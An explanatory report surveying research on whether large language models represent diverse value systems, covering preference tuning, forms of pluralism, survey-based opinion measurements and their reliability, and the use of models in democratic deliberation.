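# Can large language models represent diverse value systems and support democratic consensus building?

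## What it means for a language model to represent values and support consensus

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers usually then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. People ask these assistants about abortion, immigration and taxes. Researchers and public bodies have also begun to try them in democratic procedures, where they condense thousands of comments into a summary, draft a statement that people on opposite sides can sign, or answer in place of absent citizens. The worry in all these uses is that a program trained by one company may reflect some people's values much better than others'. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with different values, rather than one average set of values.

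Here, a model's "values" are a pattern in its output: which considerations appear in its answers, which conclusions those answers recommend, and how firmly. Researchers can study this pattern without settling whether a program can really hold a value.

### How a model comes to express values

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually followed more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue either an angry letter against lowering the voting age or a speech in favour of it, because people have written both. At this stage the model has no settled position, and its output depends on the text that comes before.

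Preference tuning narrows this down. Suppose a user asks whether the voting age should be 16, and the model drafts two answers. Answer A recommends the change, because 16-year-olds work and pay tax. Answer B gives that argument next to the worry that many 16-year-olds still depend on parents and teachers, and leaves the choice to the user. An annotator, a person whose job is to compare answers, picks B. Many thousands of such choices train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score *r* for how much people would like it. In the usual set-up, the scores have to fit the choices through this rule:

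$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(B) - r(A))}}$$

If B scores one point higher than A, annotators should therefore pick B about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), arguably the most common approach to alignment.

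If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer B and 30 prefer A, the best-fitting score for B is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, higher than the score for A. That gap reflects the split, but tuning pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, so a strongly tuned model will give B nearly every time rather than seven times in ten. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits models to the "average" human preference and so treats human variation as noise. The result may be a model that encodes one consensus value system, according to *Whose Alignment?* (2026). Pooling comparisons works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, although the annotators never set out to vote. They also don't fully control the outcome, because the project managers and clients above them often select which values take priority, according to *Reflections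 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "pluralistic". One example that shows how much these meanings differ is a country where 70% of adults want to keep the voting age at 18 and 30% want to lower it to 16.

Overton pluralism means giving the full range of reasonable views within one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model meets this standard on the voting age if it presents both positions with their reasons. The exact split hardly matters, since a view that 30%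 of adults hold easily counts as reasonable.

Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a stated perspective on request. If a user asks for the case for letting 16-year-olds vote as a supporter would make it, the answer has to give the reasons supporters actually have, not an opponent's caricature of them.

Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. The model has to produce each answer as often as a target population does, so that 100 separate one-word replies come out as roughly 70 "no" and 30 "yes". For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a group of people *g*, this means:

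$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, g) \approx P_{\text{people}}(y \mid x, g)$$

A model can pass one test of pluralism and fail another, so calling it pluralistic is not very informative unless the test is named. An assistant that writes fair two-sided essays but always answers "no" when a user insists on one word passes the Overton test and fails the distributional one. An assistant that gives only one-line replies, 70% of them "no" and 30% "yes", matches the country's split of opinion exactly, but each user sees only one side. A third assistant could argue either side very well on request but push the majority view on everyone who makes no request.

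Someone also has to specify which people the model should represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a constructed example to show that a model can match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. The same can happen in the voting-age example. Suppose half the country's adults are under 45, and 50% of them want votes at 16, compared with 10% of the older adults. Overall support is then 30%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures also arrives at 30%, so it would match the national figure exactly while being wrong by 40 percentage points about each group.

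Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each kind of pluralism has drawbacks. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide what is reasonable, and a careless decision creates false balance by giving a fringe view as much room as a well-supported one. Steerable pluralism risks stereotyping when a model is steered by a broad label. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear which population an assistant with users everywhere should match. Research has also covered the three unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that tied at least one of these aims to a definite human population, and sorted them into 38 entries because some works pursue several aims. Only four entries concern Overton pluralism, against 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional. Their search did not cover the whole field, but the shortage of Overton work matters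 because the Overton test is the natural one for a model that gives people advice.

### Adding up preferences, reaching agreement and deliberating

A model could pass all three tests without helping people decide anything together. Democratic theorists distinguish three activities here that are easy to confuse.

Aggregation turns many people's preferences into one collective decision. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes an aggregation rule as a function that takes votes and returns a decision. Under majority rule, the 70–30 country keeps its voting age at 18, and its citizens don't have to discuss it first. Majority rule can fail when there are more than two options. Suppose a third of voters rank the possible ages 16, 17, 18, another third rank them 17, 18, 16, and the rest rank them 18, 16, 17. Two thirds then prefer 16 to 17, two thirds prefer 17 to 18,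 and two thirds prefer 18 to 16. Every option loses to another, so there is no "will of the majority".

Consensus can mean agreement on a conclusion or on a shared statement, and people can agree on a statement while still disagreeing about the conclusion. The sentence "young people deserve a stronger voice in decisions that affect them" might win the support of 95% of the country and leave the 70–30 split unchanged. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) describes how this happens in mediation. Environmentalists may endorse "responsible development" because they fear the alternative is irresponsible development, even though they would prefer no development at all. High endorsement of a text is therefore stronger evidence that people can live with it than that they agree with one another.

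Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may revise their views before a decision. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define it minimally, as communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. This definition allows for bad deliberation as well as good. Deliberation may end in agreement or in a vote. List thinks it can't be relied on to produce agreement, and that "first talk, then vote" is the more realistic model. A small Australian case supports his view. In 2000 a citizens' jury of 12 people spent four days discussing the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a tropical rainforest. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. At the end, seven favoured closing the road. Jurors had moved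 towards one end of the range of options rather than towards a compromise, but five still preferred something else.

Earlier theorists, above all the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, treated reasoned consensus as the goal of deliberation. Critics replied that appeals to the common good easily become appeals to the interests of the powerful, and that pressure to agree silences people with good grounds for dissent. Many deliberative theorists have since settled on a less demanding goal called meta-consensus, in which people may still disagree but share an understanding of which considerations bear on a question and how they lead to different conclusions. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) divides meta-consensus into three parts: people recognise one another's values as legitimate, accept that the disputed beliefs are credible, and agree on what the choice is about.

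Consensus can exist between people who intensely dislike each other's positions. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe talks in Colorado on HIV policy, in which the 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side gave up its values, but they signed a document stating that prevention methods should suit a range of moral perspectives. On that basis, each side consented to measures it still found objectionable: sexually explicit material for gay men, and moral education in schools.

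Meta-consensus can also prevent a circular result in a vote. If everyone in the three-way example agreed that the question was simply how old is old enough, the ranking 18, 16, 17 would make no sense, since a person who most wants 18 should prefer 17 to 16. Without that ranking, the circle disappears. So a tool that helped people see what they disagree about could help a democracy even if it didn't bring their conclusions any closer together. By the same reasoning, a tool that produced agreeable statements and hid the disagreement could do harm.

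### Why deliberation is hard to spread

The best-known institution for deliberation among ordinary people is the citizens' assembly, a randomly selected, representative group of residents who study an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers invite a very large number of people at random, then draw a balanced group from those who volunteer. Česnulaitytė, writing for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), reports that six assemblies in Canada and Ireland averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* lists 716 deliberative processes, including shorter formats, in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023. Together they involved somewhat more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens.

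The political scientist James Fishkin thinks these numbers reflect a structural problem, which he calls the trilemma of democratic reform. *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics* (Fishkin, 2020) works through each pairing of its three principles: political equality, mass participation and deliberation. A random sample that deliberates gives everyone an equal chance of selection, but leaves nearly everyone out. Open public meetings combine deliberation with wide participation, but attendees are not typical of those who stay at home. A referendum lets everyone take part and counts every vote equally, but a voter among millions has little reason to study the issue.

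Fishkin (2019) notes in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that a sample of a few hundred people can represent a large country about as precisely as a small one, so the objection to assemblies is not mainly statistical. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone outside the assembly would have to defer blindly to conclusions they had no part in reaching. In response, Fishkin proposes Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in local gatherings of 500, divided into groups of about a dozen. He expects automated moderators to help with the hundreds of thousands of small groups this would eventually require.

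*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that LLMs can prompt people to reflect, synthesise their contributions and moderate their exchanges, so that each extra participant requires computing time rather than staff time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) applies the trilemma to the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from participants' written opinions. LLMs can speed up reading and drafting, but Enríquez and colleagues insist that understanding other people's views is slow, and that nobody can compress it without losing the changes of mind that make deliberation worth having.

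### Five roles for a model

"Using an LLM in democracy" covers jobs that have little in common. With the voting age as the issue, they look like this:

| Role | What the model does | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers one person's questions before that person speaks or votes | The answer covers the reasonable views without steering towards one |
| Summariser | Condenses 10,000 public comments into two pages | Minority arguments survive the cut |
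| Mediator | Drafts a group statement, then redrafts it after criticism | Members on both sides endorse the text and take it to mean the same thing |
| Stand-in | Answers as absent people would | The answers match what those people would have said |
| Decision-maker | Sets the voting age, or casts votes that count | Someone remains answerable for the result |

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) divides the jobs more finely, into moderation, translation, summarisation, help with writing, and facilitation. Moderation here goes beyond assistance and involves a small amount of decision-making, because an AI decides whether a citizen's contribution is acceptable. Enríquez and colleagues want LLMs kept at a distance from formal decisions. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) likewise bases democratic legitimacy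 on accountable human decision processes, and adds that even a model in a supporting role may flatten disagreement or amplify the dominant framing of an issue.

How well a model performs in one role does not establish how well it would perform in another. A model that misjudges how a population divides on the voting age would be a poor stand-in for that population, but it might still be a good mediator, because the members of a group supply their own opinions and can reject a bad draft. Similarly, a model that mediates well may not be able to speak for people who never wrote down their views. Mistakes are also easier to notice in some roles than in others. Participants can compare a group statement with their own views, but hardly anyone will check a two-page summary against 10,000 comments.

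*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a debate between advocates of these tools, who hope to bring the quality of small-group deliberation to whole publics, and sceptics, who fear a technical fix that erodes the substance of democracy. This report tests the most sweeping sceptical claim, that the limits of LLMs in representing people who hold different values make them incompatible with democratic deliberation.

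## Questionnaire studies of the opinions models express

Polling organisations have asked people about contested questions for decades, and they publish the answers by country, age, income and religion. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and see which groups' answers its answers most resemble. Most of this work tests distributional pluralism in default answers, those a model gives when it hasn't been told whose views to represent.

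### From a survey question to a score

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces a typical survey question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education for the sake of future generations. Of those who answered, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done".

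A researcher puts this question to a model by pasting it into the prompt with its four lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:". The researcher then records the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next word and rescales them to add up to 100%. When a company does not disclose these probabilities, the researcher asks the question many times and counts the answers, or asks the model to state the percentages.

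Next comes the comparison with people. Suppose the model puts all its probability on "a top priority". The Wasserstein distance measures how far that probability would have to move, in steps along the scale, to reproduce the human answers:

| Answer | People | Model | Steps from the model's answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Important, not top | 34.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.340 |
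| A lower priority | 8.2% | 0% | 2 | 0.164 |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 0% | 3 | 0.117 |

The costs add up to a distance *W* of 0.621. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turn this distance into an alignment score between 0 and 1, where *N* is the number of options, and average the score over all questions:

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1} = 1 - \frac{0.621}{3} \approx 0.79$$

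They count steps because the options have an order. If every American had chosen "a top priority", a model that always answered "important" would be closer to the public than one that always answered "should not be done". A measure that ignores order would give both models the same score.

A model that never gives the answers chosen by 46% of the public still scores 0.79 on this item, and one that picked letters at random would score 0.71. The scores therefore mean little without a comparison, such as how closely two groups of people match each other.

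### The founding studies

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 Pew survey questions with answers from 60 groups of Americans, and put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any model did. The gap between most models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

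Preference tuning appeared to change whose opinions the models expressed. Untuned models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model, matched all five ideological groups less closely than davinci, an untuned one. The similarity score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people. A likely reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while even people in the same party disagree.

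*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of people's beliefs. The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its probabilities were also much more concentrated on a single answer than people's responses were. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people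 who speak these languages.

The two studies' results on tuning differ. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. Their test arguably isolates the effect of tuning better, since the OpenAI models in the other study may have differed in ways the company did not disclose, but it covers only one developer's method.

### Where recent models stand

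In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026), Wightman, Bied and De Bie asked ten models each of 47 questions from the European Social Survey 20 times. They compared each model's most frequent answers with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On the questions that all ten models answered, GPT-5.5 scored 0.581, DeepSeek V4 0.608 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.745, where 1 means identical answers.

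Opus 4.7's lead should be given less weight because the model tends to pick the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody can be more than five points from the middle, so picking it raises the score whether or not the model's answers resemble anyone's opinions.

The differences between groups of people are more informative, because they looked similar across the models. On average, Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, or about one point per question on a 0–10 scale and a little under half a point on a five-point scale. Protestants and Muslims were 0.05 apart, and people who felt financially comfortable scored 0.04 higher than those who were struggling most. These gaps are modest, but on every indicator of social class, the models matched educated and well-off people better. The gap between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted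 each country to the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits, so differences in social make-up don't explain it. Part of the religious gap may come from questions on gay rights and gender equality, where most models either refused to answer or supported equal rights.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, looked beyond Europe. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models and compared the answers with those of people interviewed in seven languages. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible distance), the models' average distance from these people when answering in English with no country named was 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this distance comes from the method, which compares a single answer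 with a whole population's spread of answers. In the education example, even the most popular answer is 0.21 away from the public's answers.

Asking in people's own language still made little difference three years after GlobalOpinionQA. The distance between Gemini's answers and people's opinions fell from 0.359 to 0.348, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's distances rose slightly, and Qwen's rose from 0.311 to 0.345. A model fluent in a user's language may be no closer to the opinions of people who grew up speaking it.

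A third comparison uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes according to their residents' answers to ten questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place twelve models, most of them small, on the map. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. Earlier researchers had also found OpenAI's models there, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

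### How much depends on the question

All these results assume that a model responds to the content of a question. Suppose a model ignored the content and put 70% of its probability on whichever option came first and 10% on each of the others. It would score 0.90 with the education options in their usual order and 0.41 with the order reversed. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with the options in different orders, and their results held. Wightman and colleagues used the survey's own wording and order throughout, so their study can't rule out an effect of option order.

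Models' answers also depend on how questions are worded. Johnson (2026) reports in *Measuring the Machine* that in 2022 Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the question contained "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Nguyen and Ahmad found that newer models are sensitive to wording too. They put each question in 30 ways, combining three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by as much as 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

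To see how often such noise drowns out real differences, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The first term is the variation when a model answers the identical prompt repeatedly, and the second is the variation across the 30 wordings. They divide the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, including GPT-4o on six of the ten questions, so the problem is not limited to small models.

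This ratio is high when all the models agree on a question, even if each model is fairly steady, because the spread between them is small. A high ratio means that answers to the question can't reliably distinguish one model from another. A lean that all the models share could still be more than noise. In fact, on average, the friendly and combative tones pushed the models further towards self-expression.

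Results can also depend on how the researcher collects the answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models to answer 143 items from the World Values Survey, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. When Mistral reasoned first and Libovický sampled many answers, its average squared distance from Americans was 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries. When Libovický instead took only the most probable word at each step, the distance was 0.188, which put Mistral farther from Americans than any country in the comparison and was far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

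Questionnaires that force a model to choose an answer may record opinions it would rarely express unprompted. Developers had encouraged the tuned models in OpinionQA to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet these models refused as few as 1–2% of the multiple-choice questions. Researchers who accept refusals, however, lose some of the questions on which people disagree most. Wightman and colleagues asked for a number but accepted any reply, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused in about 21% of cases, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4. They had to leave eight questions out of their main comparison, mostly ones on controversial topics or particular institutions.

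### Right on every question, wrong about the people

Scoring a model one question at a time also misses how opinions combine, and better wording would not fix this. Suppose half of a country wants lower taxes, the other half wants more public spending, and nobody wants both. A model that answers each question by tossing a coin gets both percentages right. But if each set of answers represents a citizen, a quarter of those citizens want both. This error matters because politics depends on such combinations, since parties and compromises are bundles of positions.

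*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a steered model reproduces different groups' answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers steered phi-3, a small model, towards ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, either by training it further on Reddit posts from each group or by instructing it to answer as a member, which is called persona prompting. The further training brought the answers closer to the real ones on most individual questions. The researchers then checked whether the same pairs of answers rose and fell together across the groups in the model's data as in the human data. The pattern from the further-trained model had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human pattern, and the pattern from persona prompting had a correlation of 0.158. For comparison, the patterns from two random halves of the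 human respondents had a correlation of 0.999, and shuffled data gave roughly zero.

The method that did better on single questions therefore did slightly worse on the relations between them. The test used only one small model, which answered each question separately and so had no chance to keep its answers consistent. Libovický gave models the whole questionnaire in one conversation and still found a mismatch. With the setting that best matched Americans question by question, Mistral's answers were too rigidly linked to each other. On Libovický's measure, its pattern of links was 1.62 away from the American one, while no two of the human populations were more than 0.95 apart. Nobody has yet shown how far this failing extends to the largest models, but a good average match is not evidence that they avoid it.

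### What defenders answer

Defenders of survey methods can concede most of the noise and still point out that the main finding, a lean towards Western, educated and better-off people, has appeared with different surveys, models and distance measures. People also react to how a pollster phrases a question, and Libovický cites work by Rupprecht and colleagues in which rephrasing questions shifted models' answers in ways that mirrored human response biases. Some remedies are also easy to apply. Researchers can let the model reason before it answers, take dozens of samples, and report several measures, including one for the relations between answers.

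A more radical remedy is to ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, point out that repeated answers from one model may vary for reasons unrelated to disagreement among people. They cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which the percentages that models gave for World Values Survey questions hardly changed under rewording, with correlations above 0.96. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches by asking GPT-4o-mini about the opinions of various groups of Americans. In 77% of 1,680 comparisons, the stated percentages were closer to the real poll than 20 separate answers, which were far too uniform.

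This makes the measurement steadier because it measures what a model knows about public opinion instead of the opinions it expresses. A model could state correctly that 34% of Americans call education spending important but not a top priority, and still tell every user that it is a top priority. An official who wants a briefing on public opinion needs the percentages, but the model's default answer matters more to someone asking for advice. There is good evidence that models' default answers lean in the same direction, but rankings that separate individual models by a few hundredths are not very reliable.

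### Training models on survey answers

If models' default answers are lopsided, developers could train on survey data. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries, and its released training data is based on 100 people from each of 20 countries. The researchers kept only questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about facts or personal habits. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into everyday requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that conflicts with them. The dataset contains about 500,000 of these pairs of replies.

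Agarwal and colleagues used these comparisons to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They then posed 900 open-ended dilemmas and compared the models' replies with cultural scores from a separate study of middle managers, to avoid testing the models on the survey used to train them. The average error fell by between 16% for Japan and 28% for India.

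They also showed pairs of replies to raters in three countries and asked which was more typical of values commonly held there. Raters chose the trained model over the original 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58% of the time, which chance could explain. Raters also compared the trained model with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between replies in five countries, and chose the former 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. These percentages probably overstate what a user would notice, since the raters saw only dilemmas from a pool of 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most.

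The trained models also stayed too similar to one another, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' profiles. A different training method, which imitates good replies rather than comparing pairs of them, kept 30%, so the survey data are not the only limit. PLURAL's tests also use national averages as the target, so a model that moves closer to the Indian average may move further from the views of many Indians.

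Jo trained on the spread of opinion directly, using a loss that penalises any departure from the human percentages:

$$L = -\sum_{y} P_{\text{people}}(y \mid x)\,\log P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$$

For the education question, this loss is lowest when the model gives "a top priority" a probability of 53.8%, "important" 34.0%, and so on, so unlike ordinary preference tuning, the training rewards the model for reproducing disagreement. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on about 70% of the OpinionQA questions. On questions it had not seen, the model's average distance from the public was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model across the whole dataset.

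Some of this gain may have little to do with politics. Making the untrained model less certain, by the same amount on every question, was enough to cut the distance to 0.17. Jo also trained on one topic at a time, which nearly always improved the match on other topics, and the same effect could help explain this. However, the largest gains were between topics with plausibly related content, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions.

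The side effects were harder to predict. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey question. That copy began to tell jokes without punchlines, but it improved on the knowledge test.

### From multiple choice to advice

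After the OpinionQA training, Jo collected 100 replies to each of eight open questions, including what the model thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. There was no discernible difference between these replies and the untrained model's. The training had changed how the model chose between the letters of multiple-choice answers, but apparently not how it discussed politics. This was an informal check on a tiny model, but it suggests that a questionnaire can show a clear gain in representativeness that a user might never notice.

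In other cases, questionnaire results do broadly match how models behave. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined 840 replies from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to personal dilemmas, covering ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than people's answers to the World Values Survey in those countries, which fits the Western lean in the questionnaire studies. The gap was largest in Nigeria, but in Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. The individualist lean was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in those about authority at work.

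Questionnaires can show that a model's default opinions are closer to some people's than to others', and more uniform than any public's. They don't show how those opinions will affect the model's response when a user asks for help rather than a multiple-choice answer. A model that always picks "a top priority" might still explain, when a parent asks about the school budget, why some people would rather spend the money elsewhere.

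## Studies of the viewpoints in models' written answers

An assistant answers a parent's question about the school budget in several paragraphs, not by picking a multiple-choice option. To find out whose values such text expresses, researchers have compared it with replies that lean towards a known value and asked people whether an answer represents their own view.

### The values in everyday answers

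*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) compared what people want from a chatbot with what chatbots write. The team, mostly at Meta, chose 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "Who were the Normans?" For each request they selected three short replies, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. In 70% of cases the dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values.

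The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each sample matched to the country's population. Each person saw 20 requests and chose among the three replies and a fourth, the ordinary reply of the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave 1 point for choosing a secular reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, and left out choices of Llama's ordinary reply. Someone who picked three secular, two balanced and two traditional replies averages 4/7, or 0.57. The other axis works the same way, with 1 point for self-expression.

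Twenty-one models then answered the same requests in their own words, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced reply each answer fell on. On replies the researchers had labelled, GPT-4o's judgements matched their labels 80–91% of the time.

In every country, people's scores centred roughly on the balanced point but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression quarter. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many different systems produce much the same outcome. They took the lowest model score on each axis and found that only 41% of people scored at or above both. The other 59% preferred replies that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the typical answers of any of the 21 models.

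That percentage is approximate because each person made only about 14 choices that bore on the two axes. Some of the spread among people is therefore chance, and more reliable scores might raise or lower the percentage. People may also have picked a reply for its tone or usefulness. Neither problem explains why people's scores centre on the balanced replies while the models' scores cluster on one side of them. GPT-4o's leanings could explain part of this difference, since it had to compare free-form answers of any length with a balanced reply of two or three sentences.

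The pattern was weaker in other languages. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but varied more, and some models' Hindi answers moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saved time in Hindi. Changing the language had little effect on answers in the questionnaire studies, so written answers may be more sensitive to language than multiple-choice ones.

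People's preferences looked similar from country to country, perhaps because the requests were not political. The disagreement was within countries, so training a separate model for each country, as the PLURAL researchers did, would not address most of it.

### Why a missing answer harms later training

Preference tuning relies on people's choices between candidate answers, so it can't learn a preference for an answer that no model wrote. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One annotator would like a reply that draws on faith, and another would prefer secular advice about giving healing time. If all the candidates are secular, the religious annotator picks the best-worded one, and the dataset records another preference for a secular reply. Recruiting more religious annotators would not help, because the reward model can only be fitted to the answers annotators were shown.

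This gap is common. Annotators usually choose from at most four candidates. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. If every answer has the same probability *p* of being traditional, the chance that a set of *n* answers contains at least one is:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

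A result of 15% for four answers implies that *p*, the chance that a single answer is traditional, is about 4%. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 23 answers for a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between the range of values in a model's answers and its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less probable words. Varied wording can still express the same values. Temperature made more difference to creative tasks in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026), which asked five small open models for uses of a rope, lists of unrelated words and Harry Potter stories. A human response counted as covered if at least one model response came close to it in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the coverage of people's ideas for the rope from 21% to 50%, but a second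 group of people, equal in number to the model's responses, covered 89%.

Using more models doesn't solve the problem either. When Yang and colleagues pooled five models, each added model covered fewer new human responses than the one before, and all five together still covered less than the human sample. The models mostly covered common ideas and missed unusual ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared time to a river.

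In negatively correlated sampling, once a set of candidate responses contains one kind of answer, a second answer of that kind becomes less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by telling a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The instruction named no particular values, yet the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

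They then tested whether better candidates lead to better training. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers one value, for example by choosing the more traditional of two answers. They used its choices to train two Llama models by several methods, and GPT-4o compared the results with the original models. With ordinary candidates, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned versions won only about half of the comparisons, no better than chance. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70–90%. The experiment shows that the candidates determine what training can teach, but because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the new answers.

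Since one sentence of instruction changed so much, Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned the missing values but don't express them by default. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, found that this is more true of some models than others. They had 27 models write essays on 62 political statements in the role of people with extreme views, and measured how much of a two-dimensional political map the essays covered. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67% of the map and GPT-5-mini 62%, although both models' ordinary essays were clearly left-liberal. DeepSeek R1 covered about 1%. Most models did not produce arguments for authoritarian positions even when instructed to, so default behavior alone doesn't explain why those views are missing.

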